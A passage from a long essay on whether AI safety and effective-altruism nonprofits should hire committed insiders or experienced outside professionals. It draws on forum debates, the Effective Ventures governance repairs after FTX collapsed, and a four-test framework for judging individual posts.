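About ten members of the movement published a longer attack anonymously in 2023, after the collapse of FTX. *Doing EA Better* argued that "value-aligned" had come to mean accepting a whole package of beliefs, including utilitarian ethics, longtermism and a particular way of estimating probabilities, though a person can want to do the most good without accepting any of these. The essay described the average member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off family and an elite university, and claimed that hiring and funding favoured inexperienced believers over outside experts. It proposed hiring people with little or no history in EA, provided they cared about doing good, and deliberately including some who disagreed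 with the standard views, so that objections would come from people who believed them.

The blogger Ozy objected to how *Doing EA Better* portrayed EA's members. Defenders of the essay replied that it had described the average member, not every member, and had not judged most of the traits. Another critic thought the proposed reforms would turn EA into one more left-wing movement and had nothing to do with what went wrong at FTX.

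A more useful objection concerned the essay's evidence, which came from research on how groups solve problems. A commenter pointed out that the groups in this research share an objective, and that differences between members help only if they are relevant to the task. A team handing out bed nets, for instance, would gain from including people who live in the villages concerned. By this standard, an AI policy institute has a good reason to hire a former civil servant, who knows why ministries ignore reports, but no particular reason to hire someone who doubts that AI is dangerous. The essay also accepted that colleagues need some shared beliefs. The two sides still disagree about how many, and neither measured it.

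### Friends, colleagues and the outside world

A staff can also become inward-looking through its friendships. The author of *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022), who worked at BERI, an organization that supports research on existential risk, asked how many physicists share a house with the person who evaluates their grants. In the part of EA that deals with existential risk, the author thought, such arrangements were common. People are slow to notice flaws in the ideas of someone they like, and slower to mention them. A head of operations who rents a room from the director will find it hard to question the director's expenses. (The overlapping roles at Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA projects, raised a similar problem at board level.)

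The author also warned that an organization that has only ever employed friends of friends may have no contracts or controls that work without personal trust, and will find this out as it grows, when someone who doesn't share its values joins. That could be a reason not to hire outsiders, but it is also a reason to build the controls before hiring them, since friends of friends can be dishonest too.

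The author saw nothing wrong with asking candidates to believe in the mission, but thought it was a mistake to assume that only members of the community believe in it. The author had joined BERI with EA values but without being part of the community, and guessed that about half of what looks like a shared way of thinking among members is just shared vocabulary.

One commenter feared that searching more widely would lead to more bad hires, and that organizations tend to become ordinary again unless they resist it. The author replied that evidence of a candidate's own concern for the mission should be safer to rely on than a recommendation from a friend of a friend. Others defended personal ties because they let people make decisions quickly and with few resources. A commenter with experience of other funders thought that most major philanthropy was more closed than EA, and that academic funders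 merely rely on degrees from elite universities instead of friendship.

The best evidence for relying on personal ties came from the FTX Future Fund, which reported better results when it let people it had chosen hand out its money than when it invited applications from anyone. But these were early impressions of grants, not of employees, and the fund closed within months when FTX collapsed.

Several interviewees in the 2026 study were more worried that the field had too few people who knew how companies and government departments work, or who could talk to officials without using the community's vocabulary. One had started giving colleagues informal lessons in ordinary professional practice, such as managing people and writing down procedures, and met a lot of friction. Participants disagreed about whether this shortage would correct itself. Some expected growth to bring in older and more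 varied staff, while others thought that people hired through friends would keep hiring their own friends.

### Age and politics

Some critics say that "fit" also hides more ordinary prejudices. In a comment on Gáspár's post, Geoffrey Miller wrote that young people in EA often assume older people are closed-minded, slow to learn and hard to work with. He also thought that showing value alignment in EA and AI safety groups meant showing left-leaning politics, atheism and a globalist outlook, and that none of these has any logical connection to AI risk.

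This description did not match the experience of Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50. Gruban had to learn the subject and how younger people in the community communicate, but found this much like any change of field. People were receptive as long as Gruban was open to their ideas too. Gruban agreed that EA leans left but thought AI safety nonprofits did so less than other nonprofits. Gruban took some time to realize that feeling uncomfortable as the only person in the room with different views did not mean being unwelcome.

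Miller and Gruban were each reporting their own experience, and both accounts may be accurate. Gruban had entered the field and worked at Successif, which helps experienced professionals do the same, so people who gave up are missing from Gruban's account. Gruban also conceded that organizations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very similar to their founders, or fail to integrate more experienced hires.

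Gáspár's post gives Miller some support on age. Gáspár predicts that employers who avoid experienced candidates for fear of arguments will do so partly because they expect older people to be harder to persuade, and thinks this is probably true on average, though not of every candidate. An employer who acts on the average is rejecting people for their age, which is illegal in many countries. The employer could instead ask each candidate about the last time they changed their mind at work. The claim about politics has less support. Neither commenter offered figures, and nobody in the exchange named a candidate who lost a job over politics.

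### Whether one outsider is enough

Hiring one outside manager may not be enough to solve this problem, because someone who disagrees alone might give in to the group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students said which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud. When they did, the students went along with them about 37% of the time. The students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer. Having a companion who disagreed with the group helped many students answer correctly even when the companion's answer was worse than the group's.

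A senior manager has more standing than a student among strangers and may be harder to intimidate, but a strategy is also much harder to judge than the length of a line. A lone outsider who thinks a plan is weak has to wonder whether the others know something the outsider has missed, and in AI safety they often do. Colleagues can attribute each objection to the outsider's lack of background, as in the dispute between Shlegeris and the anonymous manager. That explanation becomes less convincing if a second person with a different career has the same doubt. By Asch's result, the two needn't agree with each other. A former civil servant and a former factory manager could reject a plan for opposite reasons, and each would still make it easier for the other to speak.

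The number of outsiders a nonprofit needs depends on what it wants them to challenge. One experienced finance director can stop an unlawful payment, because colleagues can look up the rule and have no theory of their own about it. A single outsider is much less likely to change a shared belief about which governments will listen or how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Cremer thought that this requires someone who disagrees strongly enough to force a proper examination, and colleagues who take that person seriously rather than merely tolerate them.

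Hiring several outsiders can also fail to make a staff less inward-looking. They may share the same assumptions if they all came from one consultancy, and they will have little influence if the director settles decisions over dinner with the insiders. An insider who has also spent years in another community, such as a university department or a church, may challenge colleagues more than a newcomer who is anxious to belong. A small nonprofit with only one senior vacancy can still find out, before it makes an offer, whether anyone on the staff or board would be likely to support the new manager in an argument.

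## Which jobs call for which kind of person

A nonprofit with several vacancies can hire outside professionals for some posts and insiders for others. This is the most common compromise, and few people object to it in principle. They disagree about which posts should go to outsiders.

### Hard and soft operations

The best-known distinction comes from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, the April 2026 post by Kairos and Constellation that announced the Generator Residency. It separates "hard operations", which covers specialist functions such as finance, law and personnel, from "soft operations", which covers programme management, talent management and generalist work. Kairos and Constellation think an experienced professional who knows nothing about AI safety can usually do hard operations jobs. For soft operations, they put less weight on specialist training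 and more on general competence, commitment to the mission and detailed knowledge of the field, because the work includes spotting opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

Any good events manager can book the venue for an AI security workshop and keep to the budget. But whether to invite 30 students or ten engineers from AI companies depends on what the field is short of, and an events manager from the hotel trade would have to ask someone who knows.

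Kairos and Constellation drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. But according to a footnote, the vacancies outside research that attracted so few qualified applicants were mainly ones where the employer wanted more knowledge of the field than an introductory course provides, so the figures may not apply to other operations posts. One commenter, who mostly runs educational programmes, had struggled with hiring from outside the field and found that context mattered a lot, but gave no details.

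Another commenter doubted that programme managers need so much context. When this person manages the development of a training course, a subject expert writes the material and the manager handles deadlines, staffing, budget and quality. The commenter added that expertise doesn't always carry over, since knowing Excel well is little help in overseeing a course on electric car batteries. A defender of the distinction had argued that programme managers in small organizations make strategic decisions every week and tend to make them badly if they don't understand the field. The defender conceded that larger organizations can have more specialized soft posts, which need less context.

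The commenter agreed about size, but thought small organizations could also use specialists by hiring them part-time. Those that do might even be more likely to survive and grow. Neither side gave examples of programme managers who had succeeded or failed.

Other writers also think that an organization's size matters. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that nearly every operations post at a small organization calls for some familiarity with the field, while many at a large one don't. An operations worker made a similar point several years earlier in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, arguing that a three-person start-up needs its first hire to believe in the product, while Goldman Sachs manages perfectly well with recruits who are there for the money.

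Jobs with the same title can also differ between employers of the same size. According to 80,000 Hours, some organizations, such as MIRI, have a detailed worldview that affects all their work, while others, such as the think tank CSET, cover many subjects without a strong house view. A programme manager at MIRI would presumably need to understand more of the reasoning behind the programme than one at CSET.

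Many posts mix hard and soft work. Five people in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described vacancies that employers had put together from tasks nobody else was doing. Even a narrow task can grow, as Josh Davidoff pointed out in a comment about freelancers. Someone hired to tidy up the expenses system may discover that two directors disagree about who can approve spending. A freelancer may notice such a problem but be afraid of overstepping, while a permanent generalist can act on it. Classifying tasks as hard or soft is therefore safer than classifying people or job titles.

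### From accounting to choosing causes

Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of Effective Ventures' US charity in January 2023, thinks EA organizations often undervalue experience, more in some jobs than in others. He gives three examples.

Accounting is the clearest case for hiring an expert. Accountants learn established methods through years of training and practice, and these methods suit nearly every nonprofit. A clever, committed generalist who tries to work out bookkeeping from first principles will probably do it worse.

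Research on which causes a funder should support is at the opposite extreme. Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy, where these researchers needed to share certain values, such as impartiality and caring more about problems that affect more people. An able researcher without those values would have recommended different causes.

Law falls in between, because it requires specialist expertise but legal advice also affects what an organization can publish and which projects it can run. Robinson suggests employing a good general lawyer who is committed enough to explain the organization's aims to outside counsel, and choosing the outside lawyers mainly for their expertise. Outside lawyers often recommend whatever carries the least legal risk. If nobody on staff knows enough law to question them, leaders may defer to them too much.

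For other jobs, Robinson proposes asking how far the organization's approach should differ from an ordinary organization's, and how much a person needs to know about the community to make good trade-offs. The approach to accounting should hardly differ at all and requires very little knowledge of the community, while the approach to choosing causes should differ a great deal and requires a lot.

The second question is about knowledge, while the example of research on causes is mainly about values. An employer should assess knowledge and values separately, because an outside lawyer might share the mission completely and still need six months to learn the field.

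Hiring in grantmaking partly supports Robinson's ordering. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who hires for a large funder wrote that generalist grantmaking posts often suit people straight out of university, while senior posts and specialist ones, such as those for experts on China or information security, mostly require several years of experience. The commenter named four colleagues who had joined early in their careers and directed large sums in grants within 18 months. That shows they could do the work quickly, but not that they chose the right grants, and the commenter praising them had helped to hire them.

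### Four tests for any post

Robinson's questions leave out how soon anyone would notice a mistake and whom the new person would have to convince. With these added, an employer can put four tests to a post:

- Established practice: does a profession already know how to do this work well? If so, training and experience from elsewhere count for more.
- Discretion over goals: can this person change what the organization spends its money and time on? If so, commitment and knowledge of the field count for more.
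- Visibility of errors: how soon would a colleague notice a mistake? If the answer is "next week", the employer can take a chance on someone and correct them. If it is "in three years", the person needs to be good at the work from the start.
- Credibility with outsiders: does the job depend on persuading people who have never heard of AI safety, such as a bank or a minister? If so, a career outside the community helps.

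Here is how seven typical posts compare, though each varies from one employer to another.

| Post | Established practice | Discretion over goals | When errors show | Outsiders to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Strong | Almost none | Within weeks, or at the audit | Auditors |
| Finance director | Strong for accounts, weaker for budgets | Large, if the post sets the budget | Accounts at the audit; a bad budget perhaps never | Banks, auditors, donors |
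| General counsel | Strong | Some, through the choice of legal risks | Sometimes years later | Regulators, opposing lawyers |
| Recruiting lead | Moderate | Large, through the choice of staff | Bad hires in months; good people turned away, never | Candidates from other fields |
| Research manager | Moderate | Depends on who chooses the research | Slowly | Usually few |
| Chief of staff | Weak | Large, on the leader's behalf | Quickly, while the leader is still checking | Depends on the leader |
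| Chief executive | Weak | Largest of all | Slowly | Donors, officials, the press |

The bookkeeper is an easy case because all four tests favour a trained professional and knowing about AI adds almost nothing. Commitment to the cause might still help with recruitment. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* points out that people who care about the cause will accept unglamorous, poorly paid work that equally able people turn down. But that is no reason to reject an uncommitted bookkeeper who wants the job.

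Finance posts, though, may call for experience in nonprofit finance specifically. Donors often restrict what their grants can pay for, so an accountant from a manufacturing firm might see $1 million in the bank and not realize that most of it is restricted to specific uses. This fits the view of the interviewee in the 2026 operations study who thought nonprofit experience was the best sign of a good operations candidate. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations* also lists several years of finance work at small nonprofits among the kinds of expertise that EA organizations had successfully hired from outside. Both sources suggest looking for outsiders at other charities before banks, though neither describes how individual finance hires performed.

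The general counsel is a harder case because one kind of mistake is easier to see than the other. Everyone knows when a lawyer approves a report and a company sues, but nobody can point to the harm when the lawyer blocks a report that would have alerted officials to a dangerous AI model. A lawyer who wants to avoid blame will therefore block too much, and the best protection is to hire a lawyer who cares about the purpose of the reports.

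The tests conflict for the recruiting lead. 80,000 Hours wants this person to know the organization's priorities well enough to notice when a promising candidate is wrong for it, which favours an insider. But recruitment is also a profession, which favours someone with experience in it. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* who had worked in financial and professional services complained that AI safety staff often run hiring because nobody else is available. The commenter thought these staff become cautious and prefer people they already know because they aren't sure what a good candidate looks like. An insider's mistakes would also be hard to detect, since the good outsiders they turned away would be working somewhere else.

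When a nonprofit hires a recruiter, it matters which mistakes other staff can see. They can correct an outside recruiter's misjudgment of a candidate's views on AI at the next interview, but they never meet the people an insider didn't think to approach. A nonprofit that keeps hiring its staff's friends therefore has good reason to choose a professional recruiter and let other staff assess commitment. One that already attracts plenty of outsiders, but can't tell which understand the work, has more use for an insider.

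A chief of staff makes decisions in the leader's name and has little professional training to fall back on. The argument that outsiders bring useful challenge is weakest for this post, because the leader wants someone who will decide as they would. At first the leader will notice most mistakes. The job is meant to let the leader check less as trust grows, but an early misunderstanding about strategy can then go uncorrected for months.

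The chief executive has the most power over goals, so there is a strong reason to insist on commitment, but the job also involves dealing with people who don't share the community's assumptions. In *Senior EA ops roles*, the anonymous manager who argued with Shlegeris warned that leaders who have only built alliances within EA will struggle as their organizations take on more outside partners. A commenter who wanted people at the top to share the organization's long-term goals made an exception for flexible, open-minded outsiders who hold those goals for their own reasons, but thought such people were rare. They may be worth a long search for a policy institute whose staff work with civil servants every day, but a small research group whose only outside contacts are its donors has less reason to wait.

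### The finance director who sets the budget

A finance director who only keeps the accounts is doing a bookkeeper's job at a more senior level. Choosing whom to hire is harder when the director also decides how much to spend, because that decision requires both professional knowledge and a view about AI.

Suppose that a nonprofit could spend $2 million on research now or keep it in reserve for three years. Count each dollar spent now as worth 1. If AI transforms the world within three years, a saved dollar comes too late and is worth nothing. Otherwise, it is worth 1 in normal times and 3 if a major grant has fallen through and the money keeps a good team together. Let *p* be the chance that AI transforms the world within three years, and *q* the chance of losing the grant if it doesn't. On average, a saved dollar is worth:

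(1 − *p*) × (1 + 2*q*)

With *q* at 20%, saving is better only if *p* is below about 29%. A finance director and a chief executive who agree on every figure in the accounts could therefore still disagree about the budget if they estimate *p* differently. A finance director who thinks *p* is 5% values a saved dollar at 1.33 and builds up the reserve, while a chief executive who thinks *p* is 40% values it at 0.84 and wants to spend.

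But suppose the finance director has seen many donors withdraw and knows that *q* is really 50%. A saved dollar is then worth 1.2 even with *p* at 40%, so the nonprofit should save after all. An insider with sensible views about AI but no experience of donors would have made the mistake of spending the money.

The values are invented, and the calculation leaves out important possibilities, such as a grant falling through next year or money becoming more useful as dangerous AI gets closer. It still shows that *p* and *q* can come from different people. The leaders can state how soon they expect transformative AI, and the finance director can plan around that forecast even while privately thinking it is too pessimistic. Finance directors at mining companies similarly rely on geologists' estimates of how much ore is in the ground.

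This makes an outside finance director possible if the leaders are willing to state *p* and the director is willing to use it. The arrangement works less well for the many small decisions that nobody will bring to the leaders, such as whether to pay extra for a lease the nonprofit can cancel. It also fails if the leaders hoped to hand over the budget entirely. In that case they should say so in the advertisement, because they need a different and much rarer person.

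### Research managers

The sources disagree most directly about research managers. Interviewees in the 2026 operations study were divided over how much research background the job needs. Accounts of the job at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, are similarly split. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* describes it as a job about people, in which enjoying helping others is essential, while knowledge of AI safety, project management and even managing people can come later. Another account of working there says managers need research experience as well as friendliness, because they have to give useful feedback. Many of the managers have advanced degrees in technical subjects.

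In its job advertisement *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*, MATS invites candidates with expertise in theory, engineering or management. Someone strong in theory might advise on a project's direction, while an engineer might help participants write better code. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from using one title for different jobs. At a programme where each participant has a mentor, the mentor can judge whether an experiment is worth doing, and the manager can focus on whether the participant is stuck, exhausted or behind schedule. An outside manager who is good with people could do that after learning the basics. In a research group without mentors, the manager may be the only person who can tell a junior researcher to abandon a project. An outside manager could see that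 the project was six weeks late, but couldn't tell whether the delay meant failure or an interesting result.

The discretion test separates the two jobs fairly well. The employer has to ask who decides what the researchers work on, and whether that person will have time to decide. If the mentors are too busy to reply to messages, the manager will end up making their decisions, whatever the job description says.

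### The promotion problem

All these tests apply to a job as it is on the day of hiring. Suppose a 15-person nonprofit hires an excellent bookkeeper who has no interest in AI. Four years later it has 60 staff, and the bookkeeper applies to become finance director.

The former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand saw this as the main difficulty with hiring specialists who don't share the mission. Careers in operations usually lead from doing tasks to supervising the people who do them, and eventually to running the whole organization. 80,000 Hours quotes Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, as saying great junior operations staff can "eat their boss's job". If an employer ignores commitment to the mission when hiring junior staff, its most obvious candidates for senior posts may never have had to show that commitment.

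Sometimes nobody decides who should do a job. In a growing organization, the only person who understands the accounts starts attending budget meetings, then drafts the budget, and eventually sets it. Their title may still be "bookkeeper", and nobody interviewed them for the new work.

Requiring every hire to be committed to the mission would protect the senior posts if staff are later promoted into them. But a small nonprofit would then have to turn away a good payroll specialist who thinks talk of extinction is overblown, even though he may never want a promotion.

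Another is to tell specialists when they join that they can't rise to posts that set strategy. A large organization can soften this by offering them better pay and a bigger team within their own profession. A nonprofit with one accountant can't offer that kind of advancement, and its best specialists will leave for employers that can. The same limit may put off senior candidates. The anonymous manager became concerned about an employer that proposed to exclude them from its biggest decisions.

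It seems better to leave promotion open and treat the senior post as a new job, applying the four tests again. By then the employer will know far more about the bookkeeper than any interview could have shown. Colleagues will have seen whether the bookkeeper asks what a project is for before cutting its budget, and whether they have learned the reasoning behind the organization's plans. In the bank Bidwell studied, people promoted within their own unit did better at first than external hires, which is another reason to consider the bookkeeper seriously. The danger is that after four years nobody will want to reject a popular colleague.

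Employers also need to reassess insiders in the same way when they promote them. The commenter who praised young grantmakers also said that the funder could hire only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers. A programme associate who has never supervised anyone can be committed to the mission and still be the wrong person to take over a team of ten. Employers may be less likely to check whether the associate can manage people, because their concern at hiring was commitment, and the associate has since satisfied them on that.

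## How particular hires turned out

An organization can also outgrow its managers without promoting anyone. The best-documented example is Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that Robinson helped to lead. It included about a dozen projects, among them 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The projects legally belonged to two linked charities, one British and one American, though many people in EA thought of them as separate nonprofits. A lawsuit or cash shortage at one project could therefore hurt the rest.

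### Effective Ventures before FTX collapsed

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects, and its management did not keep up with its growth. By 2022 its projects had combined budgets of more than $100 million, but neither of its two charities had a chief executive. Project leaders reported directly to the trustees, as Cotton-Barratt and rebecca (2023) explained on behalf of the boards in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*. According to Robinson, the trustees gave the work more time than most charity trustees do, but they oversaw so many projects that each got too little attention.

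In mid-2022 the two charities shared one in-house lawyer, who started that July. She covered every project operating in the UK and had no full-time counterpart in the US. Financial controls were also loose. Some projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm, had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect spending the charities' general funds, which nobody had assigned to them. The charities also had no clear plan for what would happen if a project ran out of money.

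Robinson took over after these mistakes, so he had some reason to describe them harshly, but the regulator's findings support him on several points. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which covers only the British charity, Effective Ventures had no dedicated finance team until 2022 and did not follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew. New trustees did not have to disclose conflicts of interest until October 2022, although one trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another advised FTX's grantmaking fund. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Its report is the most dependable evidence in the case because it had legal powers to demand documents and no stake in whom the movement hires.

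FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. At the time, the British charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. Both charities later settled with FTX's estate. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures to shut down in the UK* puts the amount returned at $26.8 million. The Charity Commission gives about $4.2 million for the British charity, so the larger figure presumably covers both.

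An experienced finance director would probably have stopped projects from spending money that had not arrived, because finance directors routinely separate cash from pledges. The fraud at FTX was harder to catch. Robinson doubts that even the stricter donor checks he later helped introduce would have revealed it, and thinks that catching it would have required at least an expert financial audit. The charities' dependence on one donor would have been easier to guard against than the fraud, but harder than the early spending. A reader of Robinson's account pointed out that FTX's giving relied on cryptocurrency prices, which fell steeply in 2022, so its grants might have shrunk even if the company had been honest. Another reader replied that a charity able to lose half its income without serious disruption is probably hoarding money. An experienced director might therefore have limited the damage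 without preventing the crisis.

A preference for insiders may not have caused these problems. One lawyer is too few for a dozen projects, whatever her background. The boards had begun to discuss reforms before FTX collapsed but had taken few significant steps. Robinson blames a shortage of executives as well as of experience.

### The repairs

The boards chose insiders to lead the repairs. Howie Lempel took leave from running 80,000 Hours to become interim chief executive of the British charity in mid-November 2022. Robinson, who had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, took the American post at the end of January. Both had also worked outside the community. Lempel had worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan district attorney's office and spent two years at law school. Robinson had been a consultant at Bain and a director at a start-up. The biographies that Cotton-Barratt and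 rebecca give don't mention either man running the finances of a large charity.

Robinson thinks that replacing senior people is one of the best ways to change a culture, and that the new executives and staff had no emotional ties to the old arrangements. The lack of ties describes Robinson better than Lempel, who had been leading one of the largest projects under those arrangements.

The charities wanted specialists in finance and law, so they hired more experienced people to lead the finance team and built a full-time legal team. According to Effective Ventures (2024), this expansion began before the Commission opened its inquiry in December 2022, so the regulator did not force it. Under the new rules, projects had to keep a reserve and could spend money only under defined conditions. The American charity also changed its auditor and, in Robinson's opinion, got better advice.

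Every trustee on both boards eventually left. Robinson says the charities now give more weight to operational experience when choosing trustees, whereas they once looked for backgrounds such as philosophy and familiarity with EA. At least for a time, the new trustees still came largely from organizations the charities already knew. A commenter on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* observed that all the American trustees were current or former members of Open Philanthropy. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, when two British trustees announced their departure in early 2024, one of the replacements moved from the American board.

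The repairs seem to have worked. The Charity Commission concluded that the charity had fixed the weakness in its financial controls, and the Commission's head of investigations described the charity in a press release as "on a surer footing for the future". The head of Giving What We Can, one of the hosted projects, credited the central team with helping it set up sound governance when it became independent. Robinson listed work still to be done, including more frequent reconciliations (checks that the accounts agree with the bank's records) and financial advice suited to each project.

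This case is good evidence that a large charity needs competent finance and legal staff, and that hiring them late is expensive. Robinson recalls that outside lawyers cost more than staff lawyers, and more still at short notice, so the charities paid extra for policies they could have written years earlier. The case is weaker evidence about where to find such people, because Robinson describes the new finance leaders as experienced but does not say whether they came from outside EA. The charities also gained executives, lawyers, money for reform and a regulator's attention within a few months, and any competent staff might have achieved a good deal under those conditions.

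The new arrangements also ended too soon for a longer test. In late 2023 the boards decided to turn the projects into independent organizations and start no new ones. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and separation would stop one project's legal troubles from spreading to the others. Later results are hard to attribute to particular managers. Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss* reports that the British charity sold a manor house for £5.95 million after an initial asking price of £15 million. The charity said property experts had advised it to cut the price as the market weakened. The sale could reflect poor management, a bad purchase years earlier or a sensible decision to stop waiting for a better offer.

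### Outside lawyers and an unfilled post

The crisis strengthened Robinson's view that EA undervalues experience, especially in law and finance. His account also contains the best evidence against a simple version of that view.

After FTX collapsed, the charities' outside lawyers repeatedly and strongly advised them to say nothing about the company in public. For the rest of 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval for any public statement about it. When managers found time to question the lawyers, they often learned that the advice was broader than the reasons for it, and identified more subjects that people could safely discuss. Some colleagues also thought the original advice about legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, had been wrong. The charities relaxed the policy in late December and again in February 2023, but Robinson believes it had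 already weakened trust in prominent people and institutions, since the people who knew most about the charities' links to FTX had said the least.

A defender of insiders can reasonably argue that experts who didn't understand the organization's purpose caused this harm, since a loss of trust among EA Forum readers was not a legal risk. But the case also fits Robinson's advice to employ a committed staff lawyer, because the executives and trustees knew too little law to question the outside firms. Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. He thinks deferring to specialists was a sensible default for people in that position.

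The charities had also chosen some of their outside lawyers in a hurry, and the quality varied widely. Changing firms halfway through would have meant paying the new one to learn the case. Robinson's lesson was to vet a law firm as carefully as an important employee.

People in EA have had mixed experiences with other outside firms too. Staff involved in an executive search at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), another of the hosted projects, paid a consultant to suggest candidates. They found this slightly useful but thought they would have discovered most of the best candidates anyway. In a separate discussion, a commenter suggested that results may be disappointing because outside firms can't understand EA organizations, or because the organizations haven't yet learned how to work with them. If the second explanation is right, early failures are part of learning, and a nonprofit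 that gives up after one bad consultant won't learn how to work with outside firms.

Robinson also had difficulty finding a successor at the American charity. He kept his post there when he became chief executive of CEA, but thought that different people should hold the two jobs, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. His colleagues and the board searched for a long time but found no one who matched his combination of operations experience and knowledge of the community's unusual trade-offs. So he stayed on with reduced hours, and a colleague at the British charity took over many of his duties.

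The job itself would have put off many good candidates, so this case is weaker evidence than it seems that people with both qualities are scarce. The organization was closing, which made the post temporary. The work was stressful and drew public criticism, often over decisions the holder couldn't explain. Before the settlement with FTX's estate, candidates couldn't see the confidential legal information they needed to judge what they were taking on. A healthy AI safety nonprofit advertising a permanent post would probably have an easier time hiring. Robinson was also setting the standard for his own replacement, and any executive leaving after a crisis will know things that no applicant can.

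### West's list of problems

Ben West looked at the same organization and came to a different conclusion. West had initially agreed that EA undervalued experience and wanted Effective Ventures to hire more outside experts. To support this view, West listed every major problem at the charities that West knew of and noted whether experts from outside EA had helped. But outside experts had done better than EA people in some cases and worse in about as many. West concluded that this record was no reason to favour professional background over commitment, and that hiring good people of either kind is hard.

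Another commenter did a similar exercise and also found mixed results, with stark examples on both sides. Robinson had alluded to some of these examples. The two lists probably overlap, since both concern the same charities, so the second is more a check on West's judgement than separate evidence. Still, West's finding deserves some weight because it went against what West had set out to show.

Robinson replied that their views might be compatible. He wanted organizations to value expertise somewhat more than they did, because Effective Ventures and many others had favored commitment so heavily, but he accepted that commitment and general ability matter most in some situations. He thought it was hard to tell beforehand which situations those were. One reader suggested that the main danger of hiring outsiders was mission drift, and another participant answered that drift was not the issue.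 The mixed results seem to have reflected how well people handled the work.

In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether the comparison was fair. If most of the experts arrived after something had gone wrong, they had to work within plans and systems that insiders had built. The commenter compared them to a new player joining an American football team that has trained for a different style of play. The player may struggle, but might have been an excellent choice before the team settled on its tactics. On this view, West's list is weak evidence of how experts perform when they arrive early enough to shape the systems.

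Robinson's account of the crisis supports the objection. It took a long time even to work out how much FTX money the charities held, because someone had to establish which companies counted as part of FTX, which of the two charities had received each payment, how much was already gone, and which promised grants had never arrived. An outside expert would have needed help from insiders who had hardly taken a day off since the collapse. But the objection is weaker for the many small nonprofits that look for an experienced manager only once their accounts or staff are in trouble, because a record of experts arriving late is relevant to them.

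The list is also biased because it includes only problems that became serious, and this would be true even if the experts had arrived earlier. If an accountant stops a project from spending a grant that hasn't arrived yet, there is no crisis to list. Insiders prevent problems too, for instance by warning a newcomer that a proposed partner has a bad reputation. But prevention is a large part of what finance and legal staff do, so a list of crises is likely to undercount their successes in particular.

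West didn't list the cases or say how many there were, and one reader asked for a public version of the list or a few examples. Suppose that outside experts do better in 70% of such problems, and that the problems are independent of each other. With ten problems, there would still be about a 15% chance that the outsiders did better in five or fewer. With 40 problems, the chance that they did better in half or fewer would be below 1%. An even split is therefore weak evidence against an outsider advantage unless the list is long. Several problems may also have involved the same law firm or the same two or three managers, in which case even a long list contains fewer independent tests than it seems to.

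A simple count also gives every problem equal weight. An expert who handles five minor disputes badly but prevents one ruinous lawsuit would be counted as having five failures and one success, even though preventing the lawsuit probably saved the organization.

### Outsiders whose employers were pleased

The other favourable accounts of outside hires are much shorter, and nearly all come from people who worked with them. An anonymous interviewee in the 2026 operations study gave the most relevant one, about the senior professional who learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organization more efficient.

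The story shows that a rapid start is possible, but it lacks detail about what became more efficient and whether the improvement lasted. This person's job was also to deal with outside institutions, which gives an outsider an initial advantage because they already understand officials and companies. A chief of staff who had to stand in for the director would not have had that advantage.

*Hiring non-EA Talent* describes two part-time employees at EA Serbia, which promotes EA in a country where few people had heard of it. One worked on marketing and social media, the other on outreach and relations with other organizations. Both had professional experience with charities but no background in EA, and they took the group's introductory course during their first month. The author, who helped decide to hire them, reports that they made a huge difference to the group's outreach and that one of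 them now spreads EA ideas among professional contacts.

These were specialist jobs and neither person ran the organization, so the case fits the view that outsiders can do well where a profession already knows how to do the work. But the author thinks a new organization that plans to grow quickly may be unwise to make its very first hires from outside, because early staff shape the culture. The author also thinks that people for whom EA is a small part of life are unlikely to do harm, while people who are indifferent or hostile to it may do more harm than their skills can make up for.

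A commenter described a production officer for EAGxUtrecht, an EA conference in the Netherlands, as amazing. She was a professional event manager who had never heard of EA before. Employers can judge event management more easily than most operations work, since people notice at once if the rooms are double-booked. It is harder to tell whether the right people attended and learned something, though that may not have been her responsibility.

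Another commenter on the article worried about adverse selection, in which the people most willing to accept an offer tend to be the ones the other side would least want. The commenter asked why a talented outsider would take a job that pays less than the market rate at an organization with little prestige. An insider would take it out of belief in the cause, but an outsider without that belief may be applying because better employers said no. If so, the outsiders that nonprofits hire will be weaker than experienced managers in general, and their failures will make outside managers as a group look worse than they are.

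Someone replied that many EA organizations pay better than other charities and compete with fairly well-paid private jobs, though perhaps less so at senior levels. The second of the 2026 interview studies adds another reason to doubt that applicants are mostly rejects. Five interviewees described a wider pool of experienced people looking for meaningful work, partly because of recent upheavals in government, nonprofits and large technology companies. At least three of the professionals in the study had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move. A nonprofit can ask candidates why they left earlier jobs, which would help distinguish someone who lost a government post when an entire office closed from someone whom three employers dismissed.

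### Disappointments on both sides

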